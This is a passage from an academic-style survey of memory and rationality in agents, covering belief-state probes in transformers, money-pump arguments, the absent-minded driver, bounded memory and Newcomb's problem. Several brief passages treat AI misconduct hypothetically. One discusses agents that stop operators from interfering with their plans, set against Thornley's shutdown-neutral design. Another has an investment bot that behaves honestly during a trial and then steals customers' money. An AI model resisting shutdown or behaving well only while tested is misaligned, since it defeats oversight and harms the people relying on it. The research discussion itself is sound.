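A second process gives stronger evidence. It repeatedly produces two random bits followed by a third bit, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. An observer who knows where a group of three begins must remember the first bit to predict the third, even though the second is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first was. This process has five hidden states and 36 possible beliefs, many of which give the same prediction for the next symbol.

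The probe failed on every single layer but succeeded when Shai and colleagues combined the vectors from all the layers. The distances between the beliefs it read from the network closely matched the distances between the correct beliefs (R² = 0.95), but matched the distances between the next-symbol predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). So the network kept distinctions that did not affect its next prediction but would matter later, as an information state must.

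#### What a successful probe leaves open

A successful probe is in effect an approximate interpretation map. It assigns each internal vector a belief that changes nearly as Bayes' rule requires, whereas the exact definitions allow no error. The observer must still choose which hidden Markov model to use, because infinitely many can generate the same sequences. Shai and colleagues expect networks to represent beliefs over the states of a minimal model. But in such a model, linear formulas convert beliefs into predictive states and back, so a linear probe that can find one can also find the other, and it cannot show whether the network represents hidden states or only future symbols.

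A linear probe can fail even when the information is present. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-set weights that predicts the second process perfectly but does not represent the beliefs linearly. Their networks were very small, and the processes had only three to five hidden states. For a realistic board game or natural language, a belief would need more dimensions than the residual stream has, so a network could represent it only in compressed form.

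Shai and colleagues did not test whether the networks use the representation to update beliefs. A transformer can read the earlier symbols at every step, so it could work out each belief afresh instead of updating the previous one. It might also make its predictions without using the information that the probe finds.

To test whether the network uses the representation, an experimenter could change only the part of the vector that the probe reads, so that it corresponds to a different belief, and leave the symbols unchanged. If the network's later predictions change as Bayes' rule requires for the new belief, the network is using that representation. If they stay the same, the probe has found information that the network does not rely on at that point.

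## Using memory to answer money-pump arguments

Observers who assume that a system is rational often take this to mean that it maximises expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy four axioms, they fit some expected utility function, but the theorem gives no reason why an agent should satisfy the axioms. Money-pump arguments are meant to supply that reason by describing a series of trades in which an agent that violates an axiom follows its own preferences and ends up paying for something it could have kept for free.

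An agent that remembers earlier offers can avoid many money-pump losses. Much of the debate is therefore about whether a rational agent may use this memory.

### How a money pump works

Gustafsson (2022) defends arguments of this kind in *Money-Pump Arguments*. In one of his examples, A, B and C are cups of coffee with one, two and three lumps of sugar. When two cups differ by one lump, the drinker cannot taste the difference and prefers the cup with less sugar. But the drinker can taste the difference between one lump and three, and prefers three. So the drinker prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

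An exploiter can offer C in exchange for A, then B for C, then A− for B, where A− is cup A minus a penny. The drinker prefers each new cup to the old one, accepts all three trades and loses a penny. However, a drinker who knows the offers in advance can work backwards from the last one. Accepting B would lead to A−, which is worse than C, so the drinker stops at C and pays nothing.

Gustafsson therefore changes the order of the offers. The drinker now holds A and can accept at most one of these:

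1. pay a penny to keep A (A−);
2. swap A for B;
3. swap A for C.

At the third offer, the drinker would take C. The drinker would therefore accept B at the second offer, since refusing it leads to C, which they like less. Refusing the first offer thus leads to B, so the drinker accepts A−, provided that they would pay more than a penny to have A rather than B. The drinker pays at once, although refusing all three offers would have left them with A for free.

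A similar pump works against the agent from an earlier section that scores a plan by its average payment minus three times the variance. That agent prefers a certain 1 to a coin toss between 1 and 2. But if both options are changed to pay 10 half the time and their original payment otherwise, it prefers the one with the coin toss, which scores −48.8 against −55.3. Suppose the agent owns that option and knows that, if the 10 does not come up, it can exchange the coin toss for a certain 1. It foresees that it would make the exchange, so it would pay up to 6.4 now to rule the exchange out. It could get the same result for free by refusing the exchange later.

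The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that no theorem proves that agents must maximise expected utility to avoid the risk of choosing a strategy that is worse by their own standards than another they could have chosen, although people sometimes cite "coherence theorems" as proof that they must. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't mention losses, and the complete class theorem, which does compare better and worse strategies, assumes complete and transitive preferences. The toy coherence theorem doesn't prove the claim either, because it concerns only whether a policy is compatible with unequal values for final states. Money-pump arguments provide the link between violating an axiom and suffering a loss, but they have further premises that one can reject.

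### Trading an apple for an orange and back

Let A be an apple, B an orange, and A− the apple minus a penny. An agent with incomplete preferences may prefer A to A− but have no preference between B and either of them. This differs from indifference, because an agent that was indifferent between A and B would prefer B to A−. No utility function represents these preferences, since B would need the same utility as both A and A−.

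In the money pump, the agent starts with A and trades it for B, which it does not consider worse than A. It then trades B for A−, which it does not consider worse than B. It ends up with A−, although it could have kept A.

Unlike the coffee drinker, this agent could have refused either trade without acting against its preferences. Gustafsson accepts that this makes the pump a poor way to earn money, because the exploiter may do no more than swap an orange for an apple.

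Thornley's answer is a rule: never choose an option that is strictly worse than one you have already turned down. The agent can follow this rule with a small internal state z, a list of refused options that starts empty. After each choice it updates the list:

z′ = z together with whatever the agent has just turned down.

| Trade | List before | Options | What the rule allows | Choice | List after |
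|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | empty | A or B | either | B | A |
| 2 | A | B or A− | B only | B | A, A− |

The agent keeps the orange and loses nothing. It can delete A− from the list, because anything worse than A− is also worse than A. In this example, one bit is enough to record whether it has given up the apple.

Thornley also argues that the rule never forces an agent to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming, and it can reason backwards from the final choice. Suppose the agent gave up A and now has a choice between X and Y. If the rule excludes X, then X is worse than A. If Y were worse than X, then by transitivity Y would also be worse than A, and the agent would have foreseen this and kept A.

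This guarantee can fail when something unexpected happens. Suppose the agent swaps the apple for the orange, loses the orange in an accident, and must then choose between the apple minus one penny and the apple minus two pennies. The rule forbids both, so it needs an added instruction for these cases, such as to take the best option left.

The coffee drinker, whose preferences are cyclic, can also follow the rule, but only by overriding one of them. After refusing A− and B, the drinker may not take C, because C is worse than B, and so must keep A despite preferring C. When preferences are incomplete rather than cyclic, memory is needed only to settle choices that the preferences leave open.

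### A stronger pump and its main premise

Gustafsson also has a money pump that is meant to force an agent with incomplete preferences to pay. The agent holds A, the apple, and can accept at most one of four offers. A−− is the apple minus two pennies, and B− is the orange minus one penny. Gustafsson assumes that the agent avoids any choice that might turn out worse than the alternative and cannot turn out better.

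| Offer in exchange for A | Agent that considers only what lies ahead | Agent that follows Thornley's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A− | accepts, because refusing might lead to A−− and cannot lead to anything better than A− | refuses, because refusing leads to A or B |
| 2. A−− | may accept or refuse | refuses, because it turned down A− |
| 3. B | accepts, because refusing might lead to B− and cannot lead to anything better than B | may accept or refuse |
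| 4. B− | may accept or refuse | refuses, because it turned down B |

The agent that considers only the future pays a penny at the first offer to protect itself from its later choices, while the agent that remembers its refusals ends up with the apple or the orange without paying.

Gustafsson rules out the second agent's reasoning with a premise he calls Decision-Tree Separability, according to which the rationality of a choice does not depend on parts of the decision tree that the agent can no longer reach. By the fourth offer, the agent can no longer get the orange at full value, so having refused it earlier has no bearing on which choice is rational.

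*Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* overstates what separability requires by taking it to mean that agents have no memory. In the tiger problem, an agent remembers sounds because they are evidence about which door the tiger is behind, and separability allows this. It only rules out basing choices on past options that make no difference to the agent's future prospects.

*On Money-Pump Arguments* correctly objects that Gustafsson's whole chain of arguments relies on separability. He lists it as a premise of his arguments for acyclicity, completeness and independence, and his argument for continuity builds on those results.

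#### Why a POMDP cannot settle the matter

A POMDP with summed rewards has separability built in. At step t, an agent with belief b compares plans by

rewards so far + γᵗ × E[rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + … | b, plan].

The rewards so far are the same for every plan, so they cannot affect the comparison. The rest of each plan's value depends only on the agent's belief and on what lies ahead, so the options it turned down earlier make no difference.

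Preferences in the model are also complete, because every plan's expected return is a number and any two numbers can be compared. The model therefore cannot represent the preferences in the fruit example. Anyone who uses a POMDP to show that a good agent ignores refused options has already assumed that conclusion by defining success as a sum of rewards.

A modeller could add the list of refused options to the state and give a reward of 1 if the final outcome is no worse than anything on the list, and 0 otherwise. An agent that follows Thornley's rule would then maximise expected reward. But this reward is another utility function over histories that only restates the policy. Gustafsson makes the related objection that if outcomes could be distinguished in any way one liked, every series of choices would be rational under some description. He treats two outcomes as different only if an agent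 may rationally care about the difference, and he denies that an agent may rationally care whether it could have kept A.

### Sticking to a plan

In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), Edward McClennen proposed a more general way to use memory. A resolute agent chooses the best plan at the start, keeps it in its internal state, and follows it even if it later prefers to do something else. A resolute coffee drinker plans to refuse all three offers and keeps A. The agent that dislikes variance plans to keep the coin toss, so it has no reason to pay in advance.

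Gustafsson distinguishes six versions of resolute choice and rejects all of them. In one version, the agent follows its plan even though it prefers to deviate. Gustafsson considers it irrational to act against one's preference at the moment of choice, since that preference is supposed to reflect everything the agent cares about. The plan may have been worth adopting earlier, but at the moment of choice, deviating serves the agent's ends better. In another version, the agent changes its preferences to fit the plan. This avoids the loss, but if an agent has to give up its preferences to escape exploitation, its escape is poor evidence that those preferences were rational.

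These are serious objections to a resolute coffee drinker. The objection about acting against a preference doesn't apply to Thornley's agent, because it doesn't prefer A− to B.

Gustafsson has to argue that this agent was already irrational to swap the apple for the orange. If the agent went on to take A−, he says, the first trade would be the mistake, because in that trade it gave up something better than what it ended up with. He adds that the rationality of a choice cannot depend on what the agent in fact does later, so the first trade is a mistake even if the agent is certain to keep the orange. He recognises that this may seem puzzling when the agent has a reliable rule for such choices, but replies that the rule could make taking A− irrational at the second trade only if separability were false.

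Someone who accepts separability and Gustafsson's other premises has an argument that incomplete preferences are irrational. But the money pump does not show that agents with incomplete preferences will lose money, because Thornley's agent has such preferences and loses nothing. Predicting that real agents will lose money would also require evidence that they meet the offers in the pump. Gustafsson doesn't need that evidence, since he holds that preferences are irrational if they would lead to a loss in some possible situation, however unlikely.

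### A market without a utility function

Memory can also take the form of keeping what one has unless one prefers the alternative. An agent that follows this rule will not trade the apple for the orange, so neither fruit pump works against it. Its preferences are path-dependent because its choices depend on what it already holds.

John Wentworth argued in *Why Subagents?* that markets have internal state. Suppose the traders together own ten loaves of bread and ten bottles of wine. If Ann, who likes bread, owns nearly everything, the market will give an outsider a bottle for a loaf. If Bob, who likes wine, owns nearly everything, it will give a loaf for a bottle. The total holdings are the same in both cases, so no single utility function over those totals describes the market's trades. The distribution of wealth acts as an internal state that the outsider does not see.

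An outsider still cannot pump this market. Each trader rejects any trade that would make them worse off, so Ann would veto any series of trades that handed her wealth to Bob. Once the traders have made all the trades they want with each other, no series of acceptable trades can leave the market with less of everything. If one could, the traders could already have made themselves better off by trading with each other.

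Wentworth concluded that if a system has incomplete preferences and nobody can exploit it, it behaves like a committee of utility maximisers, each with a veto. If so, a single utility function is too narrow to describe efficient systems in general, because they can be path-dependent.

### Gaining by completing one's preferences

Avoiding sure losses is a low standard, since an agent that meets it can still miss gains. Suppose the agent that never swaps without a preference has the apple minus a penny. Someone offers to trade it the orange, and then the full apple for the orange. Accepting both trades would leave it a penny better off, but it refuses the first because it doesn't prefer the orange to what it has. *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* raises this objection. One speaker holds that competition stops outsiders from draining a system's resources but gives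 the system no comparable reason to avoid path dependence. The other replies that the missed gains are such a reason.

The objection persuaded Wentworth. Wentworth and Lorell (2023) retract the earlier view in *Why Not Subagents?* and argue that a system with incomplete preferences can usually do better by completing them. In their example, John and David share a pizza and will swap it only if both agree. They assign these utilities:

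| | Cheese | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| David | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes swapping mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes swapping anchovy for pepperoni, so they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni through anchovy.

Suppose John and David will receive anchovy with probability 3/4 and mushroom with probability 1/4, and can then make one swap, from mushroom to anchovy or from anchovy to pepperoni. If both gave up their vetoes, David would lose on average, because they would too often swap anchovy, his favourite, for pepperoni. They can instead sign a contract beforehand in which John gives up his veto and David gives up his with probability 1/3. The chance of anchovy stays at 3/4, but the other 1/4 is now pepperoni instead of mushroom. John's expected utility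 rises from 1.25 to 1.5 and David's from 2.5 to 2.75.

Wentworth and Lorell claim that this works whenever a system prefers one option to another and cannot compare either with a third, as in the fruit example. If no such trio exists, a utility function already fits the preferences. They conclude that if a market has no single utility function, someone can in principle earn money by arranging the missing contracts.

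They present the argument as a sketch and list several weaknesses. John and David may disagree about which offers are likely, in which case no contract may suit both. The two also plan for the future when they sign a contract, even though they ignore it when they trade.

The contract also helps only if something makes John keep his word. If he has a mushroom pizza and someone offers anchovy, he would rather use his veto. A defender of separability can't assume that he will keep his word out of resolve, since separability rules out resolute choice. An agent that can bind itself in this way could also use that ability to escape the money pumps. The argument is more secure when the agent's preferences themselves change, which Wentworth and Lorell allow for. An agent might modify itself, or a designer or evolution might shape its preferences before any trading starts.

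### Whether the memory completes the preferences anyway

Petersen (2023) replies in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* that an agent can take such gains without completing its preferences. The agent compares whole plans instead of single trades. At each point it picks, from the plans that are acceptable given what is still available, any that was not worse than another plan at an earlier point. Petersen proves that such an agent neither accepts sure losses nor passes up sure gains, including in decision trees with chance events, provided that it knows the structure of the tree. An agent that works backwards through the tree without checking earlier points can still make these mistakes.

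In the fruit example, such an agent sees that accepting both trades would take it from A− to A, so it doesn't keep A−. If it weighed the pizza offers as John and David do, it would reject a plan that both liked less than another available plan. It can make these gains with its current preferences, so they give it no reason to change them.

A remaining worry is that the agent in effect completes its preferences as soon as it picks a plan. Petersen discusses this in the essay with the example of a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot compare hay with water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but this does not show that it preferred hay, because either plan was acceptable at the start. Wentworth objects in a comment on the essay that the agent's behaviour is what matters for safety, and that after picking a plan it behaves like an agent whose complete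 preferences favour that plan.

Each description captures something true of the agent. Complete preferences are consistent with any single run. If the agent ends up with the orange, an observer can say that it preferred the orange all along. By repeating the run from the start, the observer can distinguish an agent with complete preferences from one with a preferential gap. An agent with a preferential gap may sometimes take the apple and sometimes the orange, and continue to do so after the apple is made a penny worse. An agent with complete preferences that had been indifferent between the two fruits would then always take the orange.

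Petersen also considers agents that discover new options along the way. These discoveries can close some gaps, because the agent must avoid anything worse than an option it has passed up. But suppose its options fall into groups, such as apples at various prices and oranges at various prices, and the agent can compare any two options in the same group but no two from different groups. Petersen proves that at least one option from each group remains open to arbitrary choice, however many choices the agent faces.

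Thornley wants to use such preference gaps to design AI agents that do not resist shutdown, by giving them no preference between running for a shorter or longer time. Wentworth doubts that Petersen's result helps, because an agent could pick a plan arbitrarily at the start and then stop its operators from interfering with that plan. Petersen agrees that having several acceptable plans at the start is not enough, but points to further requirements in Thornley's proposal that are meant to prevent the agent from blocking interference.

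## Judging agents that forget or have limited memory

An agent can escape a money pump by remembering what it has refused or planned, but some agents cannot store such things, and much of the theory leaves these agents out. Battigalli (1997) notes that most of the theory of sequential games relies on perfect recall, which theorists regard as an assumption about rationality. On that view, a forgetful agent is irrational whatever it chooses. But if its memory is a fixed part of its design, like a noisy sensor, we can still ask which choices are rational given that memory.

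### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) introduced the standard example in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*. A man in a bar is planning his drive home along a highway with two exits. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, with a payoff of 0. The second leads home, with a payoff of 4. If he passes both, he spends the night at a motel, with a payoff of 1. The two exits look the same to him, he will not remember whether he has passed one, and he cannot leave himself a note.

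If he plans to exit he gets 0, and if he plans to continue he gets 1. He does better by randomising at each intersection. If he continues with probability p, his expected payoff is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²,

which is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3.

As a POMDP, the problem has three hidden states (first intersection, second intersection, trip over) and two actions. Both intersections produce the same observation, there is no discounting, and the driver's internal state never changes. His policy is therefore the single number p. One bit of memory would let him exit at the second intersection every time and earn 4.

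In an ordinary POMDP, the agent can compute its belief state from its actions and observations without knowing what policy it follows. The driver has no record of his actions, so he has to infer where he probably is from his policy. His probability of being at the first intersection therefore depends on p, the number he is trying to choose.

### Why he seems to have a reason to deviate

If the driver makes 900 trips under the best plan, he takes the first exit on 300 of them and gets nothing. On the other 600 he reaches the second intersection, where he exits for home 200 times and continues to the motel 400 times. He comes to an intersection 1,500 times in all, and 900 of those times it is the first. So when he finds himself at an intersection, it seems reasonable to think that it is the first with probability 0.6.

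Suppose he now reviews his plan and considers continuing with probability q from here on. His expected payoff is

0.6 × (4q − 3q²) + 0.4 × (4 − 3q) = 1.6 + 1.2q − 1.8q².

Keeping q at 2/3 gives an expected payoff of 1.6, but changing it to 1/3 gives 1.8. The driver seems to have a reason to abandon a plan that he worked out correctly, although his preferences haven't changed and he always knew that he would reach an intersection. If he made this change at every intersection, his average payoff would be only 1.

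The figure of 1.8 depends on the 600 visits to the second intersection, which happen only because the driver continued two times in three at the first. If he always continued with probability 1/3, he would reach the second intersection on only 300 trips. Continuing with probability 4/9 is the only policy he would not want to revise when reviewing it this way. Its expected payoff at the start is about 1.19, so a driver who insists on a policy he will never want to revise does worse than one who sticks to the best plan.

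### What the driver controls

In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) reply that the considerations at the bar and on the road differ but do not conflict. They argue that the driver at an intersection decides only what to do there, and that he should take his behaviour at the other intersection as given, even though he knows he will reason the same way at both.

On this view, exiting now is worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. If he continues, he has a 0.6 chance of reaching the second intersection, where the plan is worth 2, and a 0.4 chance of reaching the motel, which is worth 1. Continuing is therefore also worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6. He is indifferent, so he has no reason to give up the plan. No other value of p passes this test.

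Piccione and Rubinstein had described the same solution and proved that an optimal plan always passes the test. In a response, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) deny that this solution is the only correct way to understand the problem. They ask why the driver should believe that changing his mind now is no evidence of what he will do in identical circumstances later. They also describe a driver who runs a computer program at each intersection. The program calculates his policy, and he then has the option of replacing the program with one that uses a different probability from then on. This driver does control the later intersection, and if he thinks he would have declined the option before, the earlier calculation still favours switching to 1/3.

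In other problems, a plan can pass the test and still be poor. Suppose an agent pulls one of two levers, forgets which, and then pulls a lever again. It earns 1 for pulling the left lever twice, 2 for pulling the right lever twice, and 0 otherwise. Pulling the left lever twice passes the test, because changing either choice alone would reduce the payoff to 0. Piccione and Rubinstein's original article contains an example with this structure.

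### Counting visits or counting trips

The probability of 0.6, which comes from counting visits to intersections, is also open to dispute. The driver could instead count trips and divide the probability of each trip equally among its intersections. A trip ends at the first intersection with probability 1/3 and reaches both with probability 2/3, so his probability of being at the first intersection would be 1/3 + ½ × 2/3 = 2/3. Piccione and Rubinstein find both methods reasonable.

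Philosophers know this disagreement from the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters wake Beauty once if a fair coin lands heads. If it lands tails, they wake her twice, erasing her memory of the first awakening before the second. "Thirders" count awakenings and think that when she wakes, she should assign heads a probability of 1/3, while "halvers" think she should assign it 1/2.

Piccione and Rubinstein use a case with the same structure to show how someone who counts trips can lose money. Each time Beauty wakes, someone offers her a bet that pays $1.10 on heads and costs $1 on tails. With a probability of 1/2 for heads, the bet looks worth 5 cents. But after tails she accepts it twice and loses $2, so on average she loses 45 cents. A thirder refuses the bet, and a halver can too if she reasons that accepting now means accepting whenever she wakes.

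So we have to judge a rule for assigning probabilities together with a rule for choosing. The table gives the policy that the driver would not want to revise under each of four combinations of these rules.

| How he assigns probabilities | What he takes his choice to change | Probability of continuing | Expected payoff at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| counts visits, and keeps that probability fixed while comparing policies | both intersections | 0.44 | 1.19 |
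| counts visits | this intersection only | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| counts trips | this intersection only | 0.74 | 1.32 |
| counts trips, and recalculates for each policy | both intersections | 0.67 | 1.33 |

The two combinations that reach 1.33 correspond to the pairs that Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) study in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*. One combines causal decision theory, which evaluates an action by its effects, with counting visits. The other combines evidential decision theory, which also considers what the action indicates about the agent's behaviour elsewhere, with counting trips. The best plan passes both tests, so we cannot tell from a driver following it what probability he assigns to being at the first intersection.

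### What recall is worth

*The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (Berker, Tewolde and colleagues, 2024) defines the value of recall as the ratio of what an agent can achieve with perfect recall to what it can achieve without it. The driver can get 4 with recall and 4/3 without, so the ratio is 3. The ratio has no upper limit. On a highway with ten identical exits where only the tenth has a positive payoff, the best forgetful driver takes that exit about 3.9% of the time, so the ratio is about 26.

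Perfect recall restores only what the agent once knew. In an example from Berker and colleagues, recall raises the agent's expected payoff from 2/3 to 3/2, and also seeing the result of a chance event would raise it to 2. They prove that, in single-agent problems, recall can matter only if the agent can face the same decision twice without knowing it or if chance affects what happens. Otherwise the agent can fix every action in advance, so it doesn't need to remember anything.

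When other agents are involved, better memory can make everyone worse off. Berker and colleagues describe an investment bot that first handles a free trial and then a customer's real money. If the bot cannot tell whether the trial is over, it has a reason to behave honestly both times, because cheating would probably expose it during the trial. A bot with perfect recall can behave well in the trial and then steal the money. The customer foresees this and refuses to use the bot, so both lose the benefit of cooperating.

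Forgetting also makes planning harder. With perfect recall, a computer can find a single agent's best plan in time polynomial in the size of the decision tree. This is consistent with the hardness results for POMDPs, because a tree that lists every possible history can be exponentially larger than the tuple that generates it. Without perfect recall, the expected payoff is a polynomial in the agent's action probabilities, such as 4p − 3p² for the driver. Tewolde and colleagues show that any polynomial over such probabilities can arise this way, and *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) builds on this equivalence.

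Finding the best plan means maximising a polynomial, which is hard in general. The problem is NP-hard even if all the agent's decision points look alike and no run has more than three moves. Plans that pass Aumann and colleagues' test are easier to look for, because they are the points at which small changes in the probabilities bring no first-order improvement. A computer can search for them by gradually improving a plan, but it may settle on one that is worse than the best, such as pulling the left lever twice in the earlier example.

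### The best use of a few memory states

In some theories, the agent's memory is small and fixed, and the problem is how to use it. Hellman and Cover (1970) solved a central case in *Learning with Finite Memory*. An agent receives an endless series of independent observations from one of two known sources and has to decide which source it is. The agent has m memory states and an update rule that may be random but stays the same over time.

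Suppose that the tiger never moves and that the agent can listen for free, with 85% accuracy. An agent that stores an exact belief state becomes certain of the tiger's position in the long run. With m memory states and equal prior probabilities, Hellman and Cover's formula gives a lowest possible long-run error rate of

1 / [1 + (17/3)ᵐ⁻¹].

| Memory states | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
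| Lowest error rate | 15% | 3.0% | 0.55% | 0.10% |

Each additional state divides the odds of an error by 17/3, or about 5.7, but no finite number of states eliminates errors.

The rule that approaches this limit is a counter that stops at both ends. The three-state version moves one step towards "left" after a sound from the left and one step towards "right" after a sound from the right, except that when the counter is at one end and a sound comes from the other side, it moves only with a small probability δ. The agent answers "left" if the counter is at the left end, "right" if it is at the right end, and guesses if it is in the middle. Solving for the long-run frequencies of the three states gives the following results.

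| δ | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | approaching 0 | exactly 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 90.1% | 96.2% | 96.9% | 97.0% | 85% |

As δ falls, the agent spends less time in the uninformative middle state. But if δ is exactly 0, the first sound fixes its answer forever. No rule is optimal, because every positive δ can be improved on and zero is much worse. A very small δ also makes the agent slow to leave the wrong end, which takes an average of 118 sounds when δ = 0.01.

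The result depends on what counts as memory. Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz (2023) point out in *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory* that if the update rule may vary with time, three states are enough to make the error arbitrarily small. They consider this absurd, because the agent then has a clock, and the memory that the clock requires isn't counted.

Because the counter moves at random, it also cannot be interpreted as an exact Bayesian with changing beliefs under Virgo and colleagues' consistency condition. After the same sound, it may stay at the left end or move to the middle, so those two states must carry the same belief. The same is true of the middle and the right end, so all three states must carry the same belief. An agent that uses a small memory almost optimally can therefore fail a strict test for having beliefs that change.

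#### Biases that a small memory would produce

Wilson's *Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing* (working paper 2003, journal article 2014) applies this approach to human judgement. In Wilson's model, the agent receives signals until a random moment when it must decide. If it expects many signals, its best rule is to ignore nearly all contrary evidence once it is as convinced as its memory allows. With three memory states and signals that are 85% accurate, Wilson's formula gives a 97% chance of a correct decision, the same as Hellman and Cover's.

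This rule can make two people disagree more after seeing the same evidence. Suppose both have four memory states, from "strongly low" (1) to "strongly high" (4). One starts in state 2 and the other in state 3, and both receive one low signal and then two high ones. The first person moves to state 1 and will probably stay there. The second moves to state 2, then 3, then 4. A Bayesian would become slightly more confident in "high" from either starting point.

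Such behaviour looks biased over a short run of signals but is part of the best long-run policy for an agent with that memory. The model shows that a small memory could explain confirmation bias and polarisation, but not that people have these biases for this reason. The policy also depends on the truth never changing. If the tiger sometimes moves, an agent that rarely gives up its conclusion will often be out of date. Monte and Said study bounded memory when the truth can change in *The Value of (Bounded) Memory in a Changing World*.

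### Bounded optimality

Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed a general standard for limited agents in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). Given a machine M and a class of environments E, a program is bounded optimal if no other program that M can run has a higher expected utility in E. The standard applies to the whole program, so it does not require each decision to be the best one. In the driver's problem, continuing with probability 2/3 is bounded optimal for a machine that can store only one probability.

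The machine can always run its best program, if one exists. Hellman and Cover's problem has no best program, so the standard needs a margin of tolerance there. Finding the best program may be very hard, but a designer can do this for the agent, for example by picking the best rules for an agent with a poor memory. Russell and Subramanian also define a looser standard, which a program meets if, on a machine faster by some constant factor, it does at least as well as the best program on the original machine.

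Whether an agent is bounded optimal depends on how one describes the machine it runs on. If the description is so detailed that the machine can run only one program, that program is bounded optimal whatever it does. Calling an agent rational in this sense is therefore not very informative until someone specifies which other programs its hardware could have run.

### Whether rationality connects one moment with the next

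Bounded optimality evaluates an agent over its whole run. Some philosophers doubt that norms of rationality extend over time at all, and cases of forgetting are an important part of their argument.

In *Some Problems for Conditionalization and Reflection* (2003), Frank Arntzenius describes a traveller who goes to Shangri-La by a mountain road if a fair coin lands heads and by a sea road if it lands tails. At the gate, guardians replace a sea traveller's memories of the journey with memories of the mountains, but do nothing to a mountain traveller. If the coin lands heads, the traveller is certain of this while on the mountain road. At the gate, it seems that the traveller's confidence in heads should drop to 1/2, because the traveller would now have the same memories either way, even though this traveller has forgotten nothing and learned nothing that counts against heads.

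An ordinary Bayes filter would leave the probability of heads at 1. But the traveller's internal state at the gate is the same after both journeys, so under any policy the traveller must bet the same way after both. A traveller who bet as though certain of heads would lose on half of all journeys. The best policy is to bet as though the probability were 1/2.

In *The Forgetful Passenger*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) likewise argue that probabilities can change without new information. In their example, a car exits at each of two intersections with probability 1/2, so it passes both with probability 1/4. A passenger who cannot tell the intersections apart, and who weights each by how often the car reaches it, raises this probability to 1/3 on reaching an intersection, even though the car was certain to reach at least one.

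In *Time-Slice Rationality* (2015), Brian Hedden argues that each requirement of rationality concerns only a single moment. On his view, people should treat their beliefs about their own past and future attitudes the same way they treat their beliefs about other people's attitudes. One of his reasons is that personal identity over time is puzzling. If a machine made two copies of someone and destroyed the original, philosophers would disagree about which copy, if either, was that person. Hedden thinks that what the copies should believe cannot depend on the answer. He replaces updating with the rule that one's probabilities at each moment should be those that a fixed prior assigns given one's total present evidence.

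Abelard Podgorski objected in *A Reply to the Synchronist* (2016) that we also criticise people for how they form, reconsider and revise their attitudes over time. A related worry is that someone could switch between a probability of 0.6 and one of 0.7 every minute while the evidence stays the same, and be rational at every moment if the evidence permits both. Hedden avoids the problem by holding that a body of evidence supports only one probability. Someone who rejects that claim has to accept the switching as rational or add a norm that connects attitudes at different times.

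The dispute makes no practical difference to a norm of keeping a belief state as long as the agent has perfect recall. Hedden's rule conditions the prior on the whole history, and the Bayes filter gives the same result by updating one step at a time. On Hedden's view, an agent that has stored an old belief but not the observations behind it should treat that belief like a colleague's report and trust it as far as the present evidence supports its reliability.

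The two norms give different verdicts on the three-state counter. When the counter is at its left end, the tiger is on the left with probability 0.97. After a sound from the right, the correct probability given the memory state and the sound is 0.85. The counter then usually stays in the same state and keeps no record of the sound, so the probability given its memory state alone is again 0.97. A defender of Bayesian updating over time would object that confidence has risen without any new evidence. On Hedden's view, an agent with these probabilities is rational at each moment. The counter is also nearly the best possible three-state machine by the standard of bounded optimality.

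On Hedden's view, an agent can still have a good reason to keep records, because it can foresee that they will improve its later choices. That reason depends on the resources the memory requires and on how others will respond to it, as the investment bot example shows. The claim that forgetting is irrational even when remembering would bring no benefit requires a norm that connects different times, and Hedden denies that any such norms exist.

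## Checking the boundary between agent and environment

Both the disputes about forgetful agents and the POMDP model assume that we can tell the agent apart from its environment. A POMDP also makes three assumptions about how the two interact, each of which can fail: the environment responds to the agent's actions and not to its policy, the true environment is one the agent considers possible, and the agent's thinking happens outside the environment and takes no time or resources.

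### When the world responds to the policy

In Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick discussed in 1969, an agent may take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent box that contains $1,000. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time.

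As a POMDP, the problem has two hidden states, because the opaque box is either full or empty. If p is the agent's belief that it is full, the expected rewards are

- 1,000,000p for taking one box;
- 1,000,000p + 1,000 for taking both.

Whatever the agent believes about the opaque box, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking only that one, so a belief-state planner always takes both. But an agent with a policy of taking only the opaque box finds it full 99% of the time and averages $990,000, while an agent with a policy of taking both finds it full 1% of the time and averages $11,000.

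The planner's arithmetic is correct. The problem is the starting distribution b₀, which is a fixed part of the tuple, so the model assigns the box the same chance of being full under every policy. Learning from experience doesn't help, because a planner that usually finds the box empty lowers p to 0.01 and still calculates that it gains $1,000 by taking both.

With a different tuple, a planner takes one box instead. The modeller can use an MDP with a single state and assign an expected reward of 990,000 to taking one box and 11,000 to taking both. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) note in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* that an ordinary MDP can represent the problem if the predictor forecasts the action itself with a fixed accuracy and the agent cannot randomise unpredictably.

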